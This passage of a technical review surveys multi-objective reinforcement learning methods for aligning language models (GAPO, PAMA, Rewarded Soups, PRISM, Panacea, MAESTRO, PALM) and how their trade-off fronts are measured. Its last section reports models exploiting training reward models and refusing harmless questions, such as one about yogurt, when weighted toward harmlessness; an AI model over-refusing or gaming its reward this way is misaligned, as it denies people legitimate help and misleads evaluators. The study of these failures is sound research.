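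COVER also reacts slowly. When the news summaries collapsed, it raised the weight on coverage from the first step, but coverage still ended at 0.053, compared with 0.054 under fixed weights. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, only the lowest target helped reliably, and a high target sometimes made training less stable. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one objective at the expense of another and doesn't improve the whole trade-off.

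### Combining gradients instead of rewards

Gradient methods compute a separate gradient for each objective and look for a direction that improves all of them. The best known is the *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA). It finds the weights αᵢ, non-negative and summing to one, that minimise

‖α₁g₁ + … + α_d g_d‖²

where gᵢ is the gradient of objective i. If the minimum is above zero, a small step in the combined direction improves every objective. If it is zero, no direction improves all of them at once, and the policy is *Pareto stationary*. Every Pareto-optimal policy is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto-stationary policy can be far from optimal.

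Suppose two gradients have squared lengths of 0.04 and 0.25 and a dot product of −0.06, as in the covariance example. MGDA then gives the first a weight of about 0.76 and the second 0.24. A small step improves both objectives by the same amount, 0.0156 times the step size. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, prove that such a step improves all objectives with positive weights equally.

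Some researchers regard the equal progress that the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) makes on every objective as a flaw. An objective that is nearly finished has a small gradient and can improve only slowly, so requiring equal progress slows the others too. If its gradient reaches zero, MGDA gives it all the weight and the model stops learning, even if the other objectives have barely improved. A language model could in principle stop learning this way once it has mastered the output format.

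Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length, or by the square of its length, and then applies MGDA. When the gradients in the example are divided by their lengths, MGDA gives them equal weights, and the second objective improves 2.5 times as fast as the first. This is equivalent to weighting the original gradients by about 0.71 and 0.29, the same weights GDPO produced by normalising the rewards.

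Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for helpfulness and harmlessness. On one test set, MGDA scored 7.34 for helpfulness and 5.94 for harmlessness, while GAPO scored 7.48 and 7.92. They used the same reward models for training and scoring, so over-optimisation could have inflated these figures, but GAPO also did well when GPT-4o judged the responses. A version of GAPO with user-chosen weights did better than ordinary weighted rewards when preferences were balanced, and slightly worse when they favoured one objective.

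These methods need one backward pass for each objective, whereas a weighted sum of rewards needs only one. They also have to store the gradients, and for a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per number, so three take 42. Li and colleagues avoided this by using only the gradients of the last layer, which may not represent the rest of the network.

### PAMA's shortcut

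In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) replace the gradients in MGDA's problem with advantages. Advantages are single numbers, so the solution in their algorithm, PAMA, takes almost no time to compute. They estimate that for ten objectives and 10 billion parameters, MGDA's calculation takes about 10¹² operations and PAMA's takes ten.

The comparison makes the saving look larger than it is. Training usually takes an estimated six operations per parameter per token, so 10¹² operations would train a 10-billion-parameter model on only about 17 tokens. The real savings come from avoiding the extra backward passes and not having to store the gradients.

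PAMA sets every negative advantage to zero, then chooses the weights that make the combined advantage as small as possible. A response that did better than expected on every objective therefore gets the smallest of its advantages. Any other response gets zero, so the model learns nothing from it.

This rule can stop too early. Suppose a model is equally likely to give response A, which scores (1, 0), response B, which scores (0, 1), and a useless response, which scores (0, 0). The average score on each objective is 1/3. A and B are each above average on only one objective, and the useless response is below average on both, so all three get zero. Yet moving probability from the useless response to A and B would improve both objectives. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-stationary point, but they treat the policy as a single number with one set of weights, so the proof doesn't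 cover this case, where the weights differ from response to response.

In their own tests, PAMA did well. They trained GPT-2 to write long, positive film reviews, and PAMA scored 2.32 on sentiment and 1.42 on length, against 1.62 and 1.23 for fixed weights. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, where the objectives were harmlessness and length, the results were less clear:

| Method | Harmlessness | Length reward |
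|---|---|---|
| PAMA | 0.44 | 3.14 |
| Fixed weights | −0.13 | 5.35 |
| A cheaper version of MGDA | −0.28 | 9.08 |

PAMA was the most harmless and had the lowest length reward, so none of the three dominates another. This experiment used one random seed.

In Lu and Jiang's later comparison, PAMA failed to learn the maths task with either base model, and it hardly changed the policy of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model. In the instruction-following test, its responses grew to the maximum length. PAMA likely failed in maths because few early answers scored better than expected on accuracy, clarity and conciseness at once, which left it little to learn from. In the film-review task, by contrast, a response can easily be both longer and more positive than average.

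### Saturation, Pareto ranks and credit for tokens

Other proposals from 2026 change different parts of the calculation. Some lower a reward's weight as it approaches its maximum. For example, in the group where one response in 16 failed, multiplying the normalised reward by the failure rate would shrink the failed response's contribution from −3.75 to about −0.23. This suits rewards for format and length, but it can be dangerous for safety, where a developer may care most about the last 1% of failures.

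A second group of methods ranks responses by Pareto dominance and rewards those that no other response to the same prompt dominates. The rewards don't need a common scale, and the ranking solves the problem that stopped PAMA, since A and B would both rank above the useless response. However, the ranks don't reflect how much each objective matters, and they distinguish less well between responses as objectives are added. Among 16 responses with unrelated rewards and no ties, an average of 3.4 are undominated with two objectives and 6.5 with three.

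A third approach gives different tokens different advantages. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a missing marker at the end also lowers the advantage of the correct reasoning before it. If the format reward affected only the tokens that set the format, the reasoning could keep its full credit for the right answer. This requires knowing which tokens determined each reward, which is easy for a marker but much harder for helpfulness or length.

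## Covering many trade-offs when every policy is a large model

Training with PPO, GRPO or GDPO on a weighted sum of rewards produces one policy for one trade-off. When users want different trade-offs or the right weights are unknown, MORL researchers usually train more policies to form a coverage set. For a language model, each extra policy requires another training run on billions of parameters, so most work on this problem tries to cover many trade-offs with one or a few runs.

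### How MORL covers a front

The simplest method is to solve the problem again for every weight vector on a grid. Kubo and colleagues did this with 100 weight vectors for a planning problem with four states and two actions.

*Optimistic linear support*, an algorithm that Roijers and others developed in the 2010s, chooses the weights as it runs. With two objectives, it starts by training on each one alone. Suppose this gives a dam operator one plan worth (10, 0) and another worth (0, 10). If w is the weight on objective 1, the plans have weighted values of 10w and 10(1 − w). Both equal 5 at w = 0.5, where a new plan could help most. The best achievable value is a convex function of the weights, so at w = 0.5 it can be at most 10, the average of the best values at w = 0 and w = 1.

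Training at w = 0.5 then finds a plan worth (8, 8). This plan ties with one of the earlier plans at w = 0.2 and with the other at w = 0.8. If training at those two weights finds no plan with a weighted sum above 8, convexity rules out a plan better than these three at any weight, and the algorithm stops. By then, five training runs have produced three plans, at least one of which is best for any given weighted sum.

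Evolutionary methods keep a population of policies. They vary these policies or continue training them under different weights, then score the results on every objective. They keep the policies that no other policy dominates and favour those in parts of the front with few policies. Unlike optimistic linear support, they can keep policies that are not optimal under any weighted sum of the objectives.

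Methods like these are practical because the policies are small. A network for controlling a simulated robot might have 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 6 outputs, or about 72,000 parameters. A language model with 7 billion parameters is almost 100,000 times as large. When Kubo and colleagues compared six methods on eight simulated tasks, they ran every combination of method and task with eight random seeds, which takes at least 384 training runs.

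### The price of one run per weight vector

With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives give 11 weight vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). For d objectives, the number is the binomial coefficient "d + 9 choose d − 1", which grows quickly with d.

Lee and colleagues trained a separate Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters for each of 11 weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness. This took 101.94 hours on an A100 graphics processor (GPU), or about 9.3 hours per model. The table extends that rate to more objectives, with an assumed size of 14 gigabytes for each full copy of the model.

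| Objectives | Weight vectors | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 102 | 154 GB |
| 3 | 66 | 612 | 924 GB |
| 4 | 286 | 2,650 | 4 TB |
| 5 | 1,001 | 9,277 | 14 TB |

A large company could afford even the runs in the last row, but these were short runs on a small model. A developer with five objectives would have to pay a thousand times the cost of a single run, however expensive that run is.

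Storage is the easiest part to fix. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Zhong and colleagues put one adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model at nearly 20 million parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 40 megabytes, so 1,001 adapters would fit in 40 gigabytes. Each adapter would still need its own training run, and each resulting policy would need its own tests. Kim and colleagues point out that human review and red-teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) can be expensive for every candidate.

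Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Optimization* that training many policies and evolving populations of them is too inefficient for large language models. They see more promise in training a few policies and combining them.

### Merging the parameters of specialists

*Rewarded Soups*, a method from 2023, needs one training run per objective. Each run starts from the same pretrained model and produces a specialist. To serve a user with weight vector w, the developer averages the specialists' parameters:

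θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + … + w_dθ_d

where θᵢ contains all the parameters of the specialist for objective i. The developer has to store d specialists, but the merged model costs no more to run than one of them. A user with different weights needs a new merge, however, and Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, consider it expensive to do this for every query.

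Averaging the parameters of two networks would normally ruin the result, because networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. If unit 1 detects medical questions in one network and unit 2 does so in the other, the average has two units that each detect them badly. Fine-tuning from a shared pretrained model usually keeps the units matched. Performance often stays good all along the straight line between two such models, a property called *linear mode connectivity*. MORL agents usually start from random parameters, so researchers can't count on this property when averaging them.

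Even with matched units, the merged model may not be the best policy for the chosen weights. The crude model in the earlier two-sentence example shows why. It makes each sentence formal with probability t, independently of the other. Suppose the network has one parameter θ, with t = σ(θ). A specialist with θ = 5 writes almost entirely formal replies, and one with θ = −5 writes almost entirely casual ones. Averaging their parameters gives θ = 0 and t = 0.5, so half the replies mix the two tones and the scores are (0.25, 0.25). Picking one of the specialists at random for each reply would score about (0.49, 0.49).

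*Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) treats merging parameters and summing rewards as two extremes of one method. Every m steps, the algorithm merges the specialists and restarts all of them from the merged model. If m = 1, each specialist takes one gradient step before the merge, which is the same as taking one step on the weighted sum of rewards. If the algorithm merges only once, at the end of training, it is the same as Rewarded Soups.

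The paper proves a bound on the final loss for strongly convex losses. When every objective trains at every step, the bound contains a term that grows with (m − 1)², because the specialists move further apart between merges. Language models' losses aren't convex, so the bound is only a rough guide. The paper reports better results than existing methods on small molecules, DNA sequences and text summaries. However, every merge uses the chosen weights, so a run with regular merges yields a policy for only one trade-off.

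*Bone Soups* keeps the single merge but trains each specialist on a skewed mixture of rewards, such as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), and calculates the merging coefficients from the requested weights. To reproduce weights of (0.9, 0.1), for example, the coefficients must be 1.5 and −0.5, so the merged model lies outside the line segment between the two specialists. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, Bone Soups was the strongest of the methods that combine models after training, but it was sensitive to how skewed the mixtures were.

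The evidence on plain Rewarded Soups is mixed. When Zhong and colleagues used it for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness, most of the merged models clustered in one corner of the front. Kong and colleagues expect merging to work when objectives are correlated and to work less well when they compete, which is when a developer most needs a choice of trade-offs.

### Mixing scores for the next token

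A developer can also run all the specialists side by side and combine their predictions instead of merging the models. MOD, the method by Shi and colleagues, does this at every token, using the geometric-mean identity described earlier. The specialists can have different architectures as long as they share a vocabulary, and the weight given to each specialist can change from one request to the next. But three specialists with 7 billion parameters each take up 42 gigabytes, and every token requires three forward passes.

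Kong and colleagues report that combining predictions markedly reduces fluency. They argue that by the last step a model has compressed most of what it computed about the context, so combining specialists that would have written different sentences can produce incoherent text. In earlier work they combined the models' internal states instead, which did better than merging parameters or predictions but worse than training policies for particular trade-offs.

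PRISM, the method in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, mixes predictions during training as well as afterwards. It uses one network with several learned *prefixes*, short sequences of numbers added to the input that steer the network towards a certain behaviour. Each reward has its own prefix, and one more represents failure. For N rewards, the score of each possible next token is

z = α₁z₁ + … + α_N z_N − γz₋

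where zₖ is the token's score under the prefix for reward k and z₋ is its score under the failure prefix. The coefficients satisfy α₁ + … + α_N − γ = 1.

PRISM trains the failure prefix on responses that did badly on any reward. To find them, it maps each reward's advantage to a number between 0 and 1 and takes the geometric mean. The geometric mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so one bad score is enough to mark a response as a failure. Failures update only the failure prefix, not the shared network.

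With three rewards, PRISM processes four copies of the text for every token it generates. It runs them as one batch, so each token takes about as long as with one copy, but the text takes up four times as much memory and the computation is four times as large. The same applies to sampling during training. On a tool-use task, PRISM came close to its final performance after about 3,000 steps, while other methods took more than 6,000. If the number of samples per step was the same, PRISM still used about twice as much computation for sampling as the other methods.

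The experiments compared PRISM with GDPO and two versions of GRPO. On science questions, the overall score is the average of the percentages of responses with the correct format, the correct answer, and both. For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, PRISM scored 62.7, compared with 45.0 for the best earlier method, and much of the gain came from formatting. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, 81% of PRISM's responses had the right format and 33% had the right answer, compared with 26% and 28% for GDPO. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the overall score rose only from 68.7 to 69.3.

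The published gain of 8 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct seems to be inflated by an arithmetic error. PRISM's three GPQA scores average 47.6, not the published 58.5. Correcting this reduces the overall gain to 2.6 points.

PRISM also did slightly better on tests of helpfulness and safety. On the tool-use benchmark, it had the best format score and the best result on one of the two accuracy measures. Removing the failure prefix lowered the score on each measure by less than two points.

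The method avoids adding up the rewards, but it doesn't fully separate the objectives, because every reward's prefix still trains the same network. There is also limited evidence that it can change trade-offs after training. Raising one coefficient from 0.25 to 0.55 gave the best result on the matching measure. But the format-heavy setting produced correct format 98.1% of the time, compared with 99.3% in the main results for the same part of the benchmark, so the coefficients may have little room to change anything.

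### Giving the trade-off to the policy as an input

A *conditioned policy* is one model that receives the desired trade-off along with the prompt. The idea comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning. In 2011, Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli approximated a whole Pareto front in one run by treating the objectives' weights as an extra input. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan took a similar approach with deep networks in 2019. *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, from 2022, take a desired return as input instead of weights.

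This works best when similar weights call for similar behaviour, so that training at one weight vector also helps at its neighbours. Kubo and colleagues note that earlier methods generally assumed this. They prove a version of this assumption for problems with finitely many states and actions, using a smoothed form of Tchebycheff scalarization. Each vector of positive weights then has exactly one best value vector, which changes continuously with the weights. Weighted sums have no such guarantee in ordinary MORL, although the KL penalty provides one for language models.

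Unlike MORL agents, language models already understand descriptions of behaviour, so a developer can write "80% harmless, 20% helpful" in the prompt without changing the network. But Lee and colleagues found that such instructions barely changed the responses of an untrained base model. After they trained the model on one pair of objectives, instructions about a different pair produced a range of behaviour four to five times as wide as the base model's. An agent that receives its weights as bare numbers would have no information about what a new objective meant.

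*Rewards-in-Context* (2024) trains the model by imitation. Developers score each training response, write the scores into its prompt, and fine-tune the model to reproduce the response. A user's weights must then be converted into target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward. The method resembles Pareto Conditioned Networks, where the agent also learns from past episodes labelled with their results.

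In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Rewards-in-Context quickly learned a wide range of trade-offs but hardly improved with more training. Lee and colleagues found that its performance collapsed when they scored its responses with reward models it hadn't trained on. It had apparently learned features of the reward models used in training rather than the qualities those models were meant to measure.

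*Panacea*, the method by Zhong and colleagues, puts the weights into the network's parameters. It changes each weight matrix from W₀ to

W = W₀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ + s(w₁a₁b₁ᵀ + … + w_da_db_dᵀ)

The first eight added terms are the same for every trade-off. The rest add one pattern per objective, in proportion to the user's weights. Training draws a random weight vector for each batch, inserts it into every matrix, and improves the weighted objective. Each matrix has its own learned scale s, because the shared terms have coefficients of only about 0.01 to 0.00001 and unscaled weights would overwhelm those terms. Every fixed scale that Zhong and colleagues tried gave a clearly worse front.

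Like Rewarded Soups, Panacea makes the parameters a linear function of the weights. But Panacea trains on intermediate weights, so the patterns have to work in combination, while Rewarded Soups trains each specialist alone and relies on the average being good. When Llama 1 was trained for helpfulness and harmlessness with reinforcement learning, Panacea reached a hypervolume, or dominated volume, of 915, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. With DPO, whose scores are on a different scale, the results were almost equal, at 0.322 and 0.319, so training on intermediate weights doesn't always help much.

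Zhong and colleagues also tested Panacea with up to ten objectives, such as being humorous, philosophical or concise. With ten, it reached a hypervolume of 0.12, against 0.01 for Rewarded Soups. They used supervised fine-tuning on example responses for these tests, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning would scale as well.

The MO-ODPO algorithm by Gupta and colleagues keeps the network architecture unchanged and writes the objective weights into the prompt. For each prompt, it draws a random weight vector, samples two responses and scores them on every objective. A DPO update then favors the response with the higher weighted score. Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.4 and 0.8. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, their totals are 0.76 and 0.48, so the more helpful response wins. With the weights reversed, the totals are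 0.34 and 0.72, and the safer response wins. The same pair can therefore train the model toward either response, depending on the weights in the prompt, so nobody has to choose a single trade-off before training.

With two sizes of Google's PaLM 2, MO-ODPO's Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of prompt. Merged specialists trained with online DPO scored higher on each single objective but gave worse trade-offs between objectives. When a separate language model judged the responses, MO-ODPO's win rate was 3 to 15% higher than the other methods'.

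The choice of training weights strongly affected the model's behaviour. Gupta and colleagues drew the weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, in which a parameter of 1 makes all weight vectors equally likely, lower values favour extreme weights, and higher values favour nearly equal ones. Training the assistant on too many extreme weights made it either helpful or harmless, but unable to balance the two. The summarisation model behaved much the same whatever its instructions when too many of its training weights were nearly equal.

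The split into two extremes may come partly from the weak penalty in these experiments (β = 0.01), not only from a training failure. With a penalty this weak, the best policy can itself switch abruptly as the weights change, as it did in the A/B/C example. A developer who wants gradual control may need a stronger penalty as well as better sampling. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that writing weights in the prompt can guide the result but doesn't guarantee it.

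In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) also train a conditioned policy, and report fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 GPU. In *Meta-Aligner*, a small network, rather than the user, sets the reward weights based on the prompt and feeds them into the language model's last hidden layer. This network learns partly from targets that give the most weight to whichever reward model scored the response highest, so the targets depend on the arbitrary zero point of each reward model's scores.

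### Training on the weights with the lowest reward

Lee and colleagues found that no fixed distribution of training weights suited all objectives. Mostly balanced weights worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness but gave a very narrow front for humour and helpfulness, where more extreme weights did better. Their method, MAESTRO, adjusts the distribution during training. It looks for

the policy π that maximises the minimum over p of the expected value of w · r

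where p is a Dirichlet distribution over weight vectors and w · r is the weighted reward. An *adversary*, a small algorithm that works against the policy, controls p.

Each round has two parts. First, the model answers 8 prompts, each with a weight vector drawn from the current distribution. The adversary replaces the raw rewards with smoothed ranks between 0 and 1, so that an objective with large numbers doesn't dominate. It then estimates how the weighted result would change with each Dirichlet parameter aᵢ and updates

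new aᵢ = old aᵢ · exp(−η · gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the estimated slope and η the step size. This moves the distribution towards weights where the model currently scores lowest. Limits on the parameters keep it from settling on a single weight vector. In the second part, the model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution and learns from the raw weighted rewards by PPO.

MAESTRO had the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness on two sets of prompts, and roughly tied with Bone Soups for humour and helpfulness. It kept its lead when Lee and colleagues scored the responses with new reward models. When they asked one of MAESTRO's models which animals to hunt for fun, it listed species when all the weight was on helpfulness, also gave advice about laws and licences when the weights were equal, and refused when all the weight was on harmlessness.

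They also compared the adversary with three fixed distributions. Its advantage was small for harmlessness and helpfulness but much larger for humour and helpfulness. One weakness is that the adversary targets low rewards rather than room for improvement. In the A/B/C example without a KL penalty, the best possible weighted reward is 1 at either extreme and 0.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would favour equal weights even if the policy were already optimal. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable reward would avoid this, but the developer would first have to know that reward.

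MAESTRO and Panacea matched or beat the separately trained models in some tests, although their developers treated those models as an upper limit. As with the gains from changing weights during training, this means the separate runs had not reached their optimum. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a shared model benefits from what it learns at other weights. This is plausible, but longer or better-tuned separate runs might also have matched the shared model.

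### A small portfolio with a guarantee

Kim and colleagues keep the idea of separate policies but try to make do with very few. Their algorithm, PALM, uses the fact that a policy trained for one weight vector is nearly the best for similar ones. Let J_w(π) be the value of policy π under weights w, and π_w the best policy for those weights. Suppose two weight vectors w and v differ by at most δ in each entry, and R is the largest possible sum of the sizes of a policy's average rewards. Changing from one set of weights to the other then changes any policy's value by at most δR, so

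J_v(π_w) ≥ J_w(π_w) − δR ≥ J_w(π_v) − δR ≥ J_v(π_v) − 2δR

The middle step holds because π_w is the best policy for w. In the A/B/C example, R is 1, so policies trained at weights 0.1 apart are within 0.1 of the best value at every weight in between.

PALM starts with a grid of weight vectors that is finer near the edges, where a small change can double a weight. It trains a policy at one weight vector and checks which others the existing policies already cover. It does this without training at every point by calculating upper limits on the best achievable value, one of which uses the same convexity as optimistic linear support. It trains another policy only where the existing ones might not be good enough, then removes redundant policies.

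The guarantee has two tolerances, μ and α. For every weight vector, the portfolio contains a policy worth at least 1 − 2μ times the best value, minus a fixed amount that shrinks with the tolerances. The portfolio has at most

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies for d objectives. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that is about 557 for two objectives and 232,000 for three, so the bound is no help in planning a budget. The actual portfolios were far smaller:

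| Task | Objectives | Points on the grid | Policies obtained | Policies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| Assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

Kim and colleagues trained new policies only for the school maths and HelpSteer tasks. For the other two tasks, they used MOD to mix existing specialists. The most compute-intensive test, full fine-tuning on school maths, saved only 20% of the runs on average, while the HelpSteer test, which used small adapters, saved 99.92%.

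PALM's portfolios generally had smaller worst-case losses than same-sized portfolios with evenly spaced or random weights. PALM had an advantage because it trained more policies before choosing which to keep, but a version that searched an evenly spaced grid with a similar number of runs still usually did worse than PALM. On the safety task, the evenly spaced portfolio included a policy with equal weights, but its response to one prompt was almost identical to that of the policy with all the weight on the second objective. PALM instead chose weights of 0.70 and 0.30, which produced a distinctly different response.

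The guarantee covers only weighted sums. A user who judges a policy by the lower of its two scores may find nothing suitable in the portfolio. The same can happen in MORL when a coverage set is built for linear utility functions.

### What each method costs

The last column of the table below gives the GPU-hours that Lee and colleagues measured for harmlessness and helpfulness on a 7-billion-parameter model.

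| Method | Models trained | Models kept | Computation per token | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run per weight vector | 11 | 11 | One model | 101.94 |
| Rewarded Soups | One per objective | One per objective | One model, after merging | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | One per objective | One per objective | One model, after merging | At least 18.78 |
| MOD | One per objective | One per objective | One pass per objective | Not measured |
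| PRISM | One, with prefixes | One, with prefixes | One pass per prefix | Not measured |
| Rewards-in-Context | One | One | One model | 20.12 |
| Panacea | One | One | One model | 20.37 |
| MO-ODPO | One | One | One model | Not measured |
| MAESTRO | One | One | One model | 8.95 |
| PALM | 6 to 13 in tests with training | 3 or 5 in those tests | One model | Not measured |

MAESTRO took about a tenth as long as the 11 separate runs combined, or about as long as one of them. Most of the time saved therefore comes from training a single conditioned model, and the adversary adds little training time. Panacea also trains a single model, but took more than twice as long as MAESTRO because it trained for more epochs or stages.

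### One general model or a front

Most of the training recipes that large developers have published produce one general model. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (2025) describes training specialist models in areas such as mathematics, programming and search, then using their outputs to train one general model. That model then went through a single stage of reinforcement learning that mixed reasoning, agent tasks and general alignment. For some prompts, this stage used programmed rewards, a length penalty and a language-consistency reward; for others, it used a reward model with criteria specific to each prompt.

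Other laboratories combine their specialists in different ways. For GLM-4.5 (2025), Zhipu AI distilled experts in reasoning, agent tasks and general chat into one model. For MiMo-V2-Flash (2026), Xiaomi had specialist teachers score the student model's own text token by token. For Command A (2025), Cohere merged the parameters of its specialists and then trained the merged model further.

These specialists differ from those in Rewarded Soups. A mathematics expert and a chat expert mostly handle different prompts, so a general model can imitate each one in its own subject. But a helpfulness specialist and a harmlessness specialist give conflicting answers to the same prompt, so someone still has to choose between them when distilling both into one model. Training specialists by subject helps a developer combine skills, but it doesn't determine how cautious the final model should be.

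A company with one assistant therefore probably doesn't need a full front as a product, but the front can still help it choose a trade-off. Kim and colleagues point out that developers often can't state suitable weights until they see the resulting behaviour, like the committee that could only choose between finished plans. A handful of policies, or a conditioned model trained in one short run, would let the people responsible for the trade-off compare real responses before committing to a long run at the chosen weights. This would also improve on the guesswork that Hayes and colleagues criticise.

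Letting users choose the reward weights makes more sense for some objectives than others. Users reasonably differ over brevity, humour and formality, and a conditioned policy can serve all of them with one set of parameters. But few developers would let anyone set the weight on harmlessness to zero. If a model takes its reward weights from the prompt, the developer also has to stop users from writing their own.

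## Measuring and comparing the trade-offs achieved

When two developers have each trained several models for helpfulness and harmlessness, comparing their results is easy if one developer's models dominate all of the other's. Usually each set is better for some trade-offs between the two goals, so researchers summarise each set in one or two numbers. The standard measures come from multi-objective optimisation and MORL, where scores have a fixed meaning. Some of these measures are misleading when the scores come from learned reward models.

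### Hypervolume, expected utility and spacing

*Hypervolume* measures how much of the score space a set of policies dominates. With two objectives, a researcher picks a *reference point* that is worse than every policy on both. Each policy defines a rectangle between the reference point and its scores, and the hypervolume is the total area of these rectangles, counting overlaps once. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the reference point is (0, 0), the hypervolume can be estimated as the share of random points in the unit square that at least one policy dominates. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), on the control of humanoid robots, uses 200,000 points for this estimate.

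*Expected utility* is the average weighted score that users get, given some distribution of weight vectors. With a set of separate policies, each user takes the one that scores best under their weights. A user of a conditioned policy gets whatever the model produces for the weights they enter. *C-MORL* (2024) calculates expected utility differently for the two methods. Hayes and colleagues also describe *maximal utility loss*, the most utility that any user loses by choosing from the set instead of the true front.

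*Sparsity* measures the spacing between policies. It is the sum, over all objectives, of the squared gaps between neighbouring policies' sorted scores, divided by the number of policies minus one. Lower values count as better, but five copies of one policy get a perfect zero, so sparsity means little without a measure of how far the front extends.

These measures can disagree even about very small sets of policies. Let P contain one policy, with values (0.5, 0.5), and let Q contain two, with values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9).

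| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Hypervolume from (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | 2.25 | 2.97 |
| Expected utility, all weights equally likely | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Measured from (0, 0), each policy in Q covers a strip of 0.9 × 0.1. The strips overlap in a square of area 0.01, so together they cover an area of 0.17. Moving the reference point farther from the policies widens the strips, which favours Q. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) therefore suggests a distant reference point when the user prefers extreme solutions.

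These hypervolumes also leave out random mixtures of Q's two policies. Counting them raises Q's hypervolume from 0.17 to 0.49, measured from (0, 0). One of these mixtures has exactly the same average rewards as P, so for anyone who cares only about averages, Q offers everything that P does, plus other trade-offs.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

The designers of a MORL benchmark write its reward functions, so everyone who uses it measures rewards in the same units and from the same zero. In small problems they can also work out the true Pareto front. The best-known example is Deep Sea Treasure, in which a submarine looks for treasure on a grid, and the more valuable treasures take longer to reach. *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) uses a version with ten points on the front. Training on weighted sums found eight of them, and the paper's own method found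 all ten. The true front for a chat model is unknown, so researchers can't count how many of its points a method has found.

Hayes and colleagues list 20 common benchmarks. The true front is known for 13, all with discrete actions, and unknown for the other seven, which are simulated robots. Even a known front doesn't guarantee a good test. *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) proves that the original problem is quite basic and not always representative of practical ones, and proposes a harder version with a complete front. *gTLO* (2022) adds that environments with chance events require repeated runs.

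Hypervolume is hard to interpret even when the rewards are exact. One extra policy at the far end of the front can raise it a lot, even if no user wants that policy. When Hayes and colleagues trained a controller for their dam example, one iteration nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. They recommend utility-based measures wherever researchers know something about what users want.

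### Scores without a zero

Learned reward models have no natural zero, so the data don't determine whether (0, 0) or (−1, −1) is the right reference point for comparing P with Q. Adding 1 to every score while leaving the reference point at (0, 0) changes which one ranks higher.

Lee and colleagues follow a common convention and set the reference point a tenth of the range below the lowest score on each objective across all the methods they compare. This makes the ranking of two methods depend on the others in the comparison. With only P and Q, the reference point would be (0.02, 0.02), and P would win by 0.23 to 0.13. If a third method produced one bad model scoring (−1, −1), the reference point would move to (−1.19, −1.19), and Q would beat P by 3.73 to 2.86. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) warns that such conventions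 fail when some algorithms are far worse than others, and sets the reference point from randomly sampled solutions instead. For language models, a natural equivalent is a point somewhat below the starting model's scores.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that expected utility needs no reference point, and that adding a constant to one objective raises every method's result equally. But like any weighted sum, expected utility depends on the units, so doubling one reward model's scores can reverse a ranking. Doubling them doesn't change hypervolume rankings, because rescaling an objective multiplies every method's hypervolume by the same factor, as *Python Tool for Visualizing Variability of Pareto Fronts over Multiple Runs* (2023) points out.

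The two measures can rank methods very differently on real models. When Lee and colleagues compared five methods on summaries, Panacea ranked first by average weighted score (0.670) and last by hypervolume (0.790). It had the highest weighted score of the five at its best weight vector and the lowest at its worst.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use a measure that avoids both problems for a single objective:

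(policy's score − starting model's score) / (best trained policy's score − starting model's score)

The "best trained policy" here is one trained directly on the true reward. The subtractions and division make the score independent of any constant added to the reward and of the reward's units. With several objectives, the denominator for each could come from a specialist trained on that objective, so that 0 would mean no better than the starting model and 1 as good as the specialist. The score is unreliable if the specialist hardly improved, but a developer would want to know that anyway.

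### Scoring with the reward models used in training

A front computed with the training reward models shows how well each method raised those scores, including by exploiting their errors. In the test of MAESTRO by Lee and colleagues, models with most of the weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions from one set of prompts, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model for harmlessness rewarded these refusals, while a reward model not used in training penalised them. The problem affected every method, so a comparison using only the original reward model would have missed it. It didn't arise with the other set of prompts, which were actually harmful, so detecting such errors depends on both the test prompts and the scorer.

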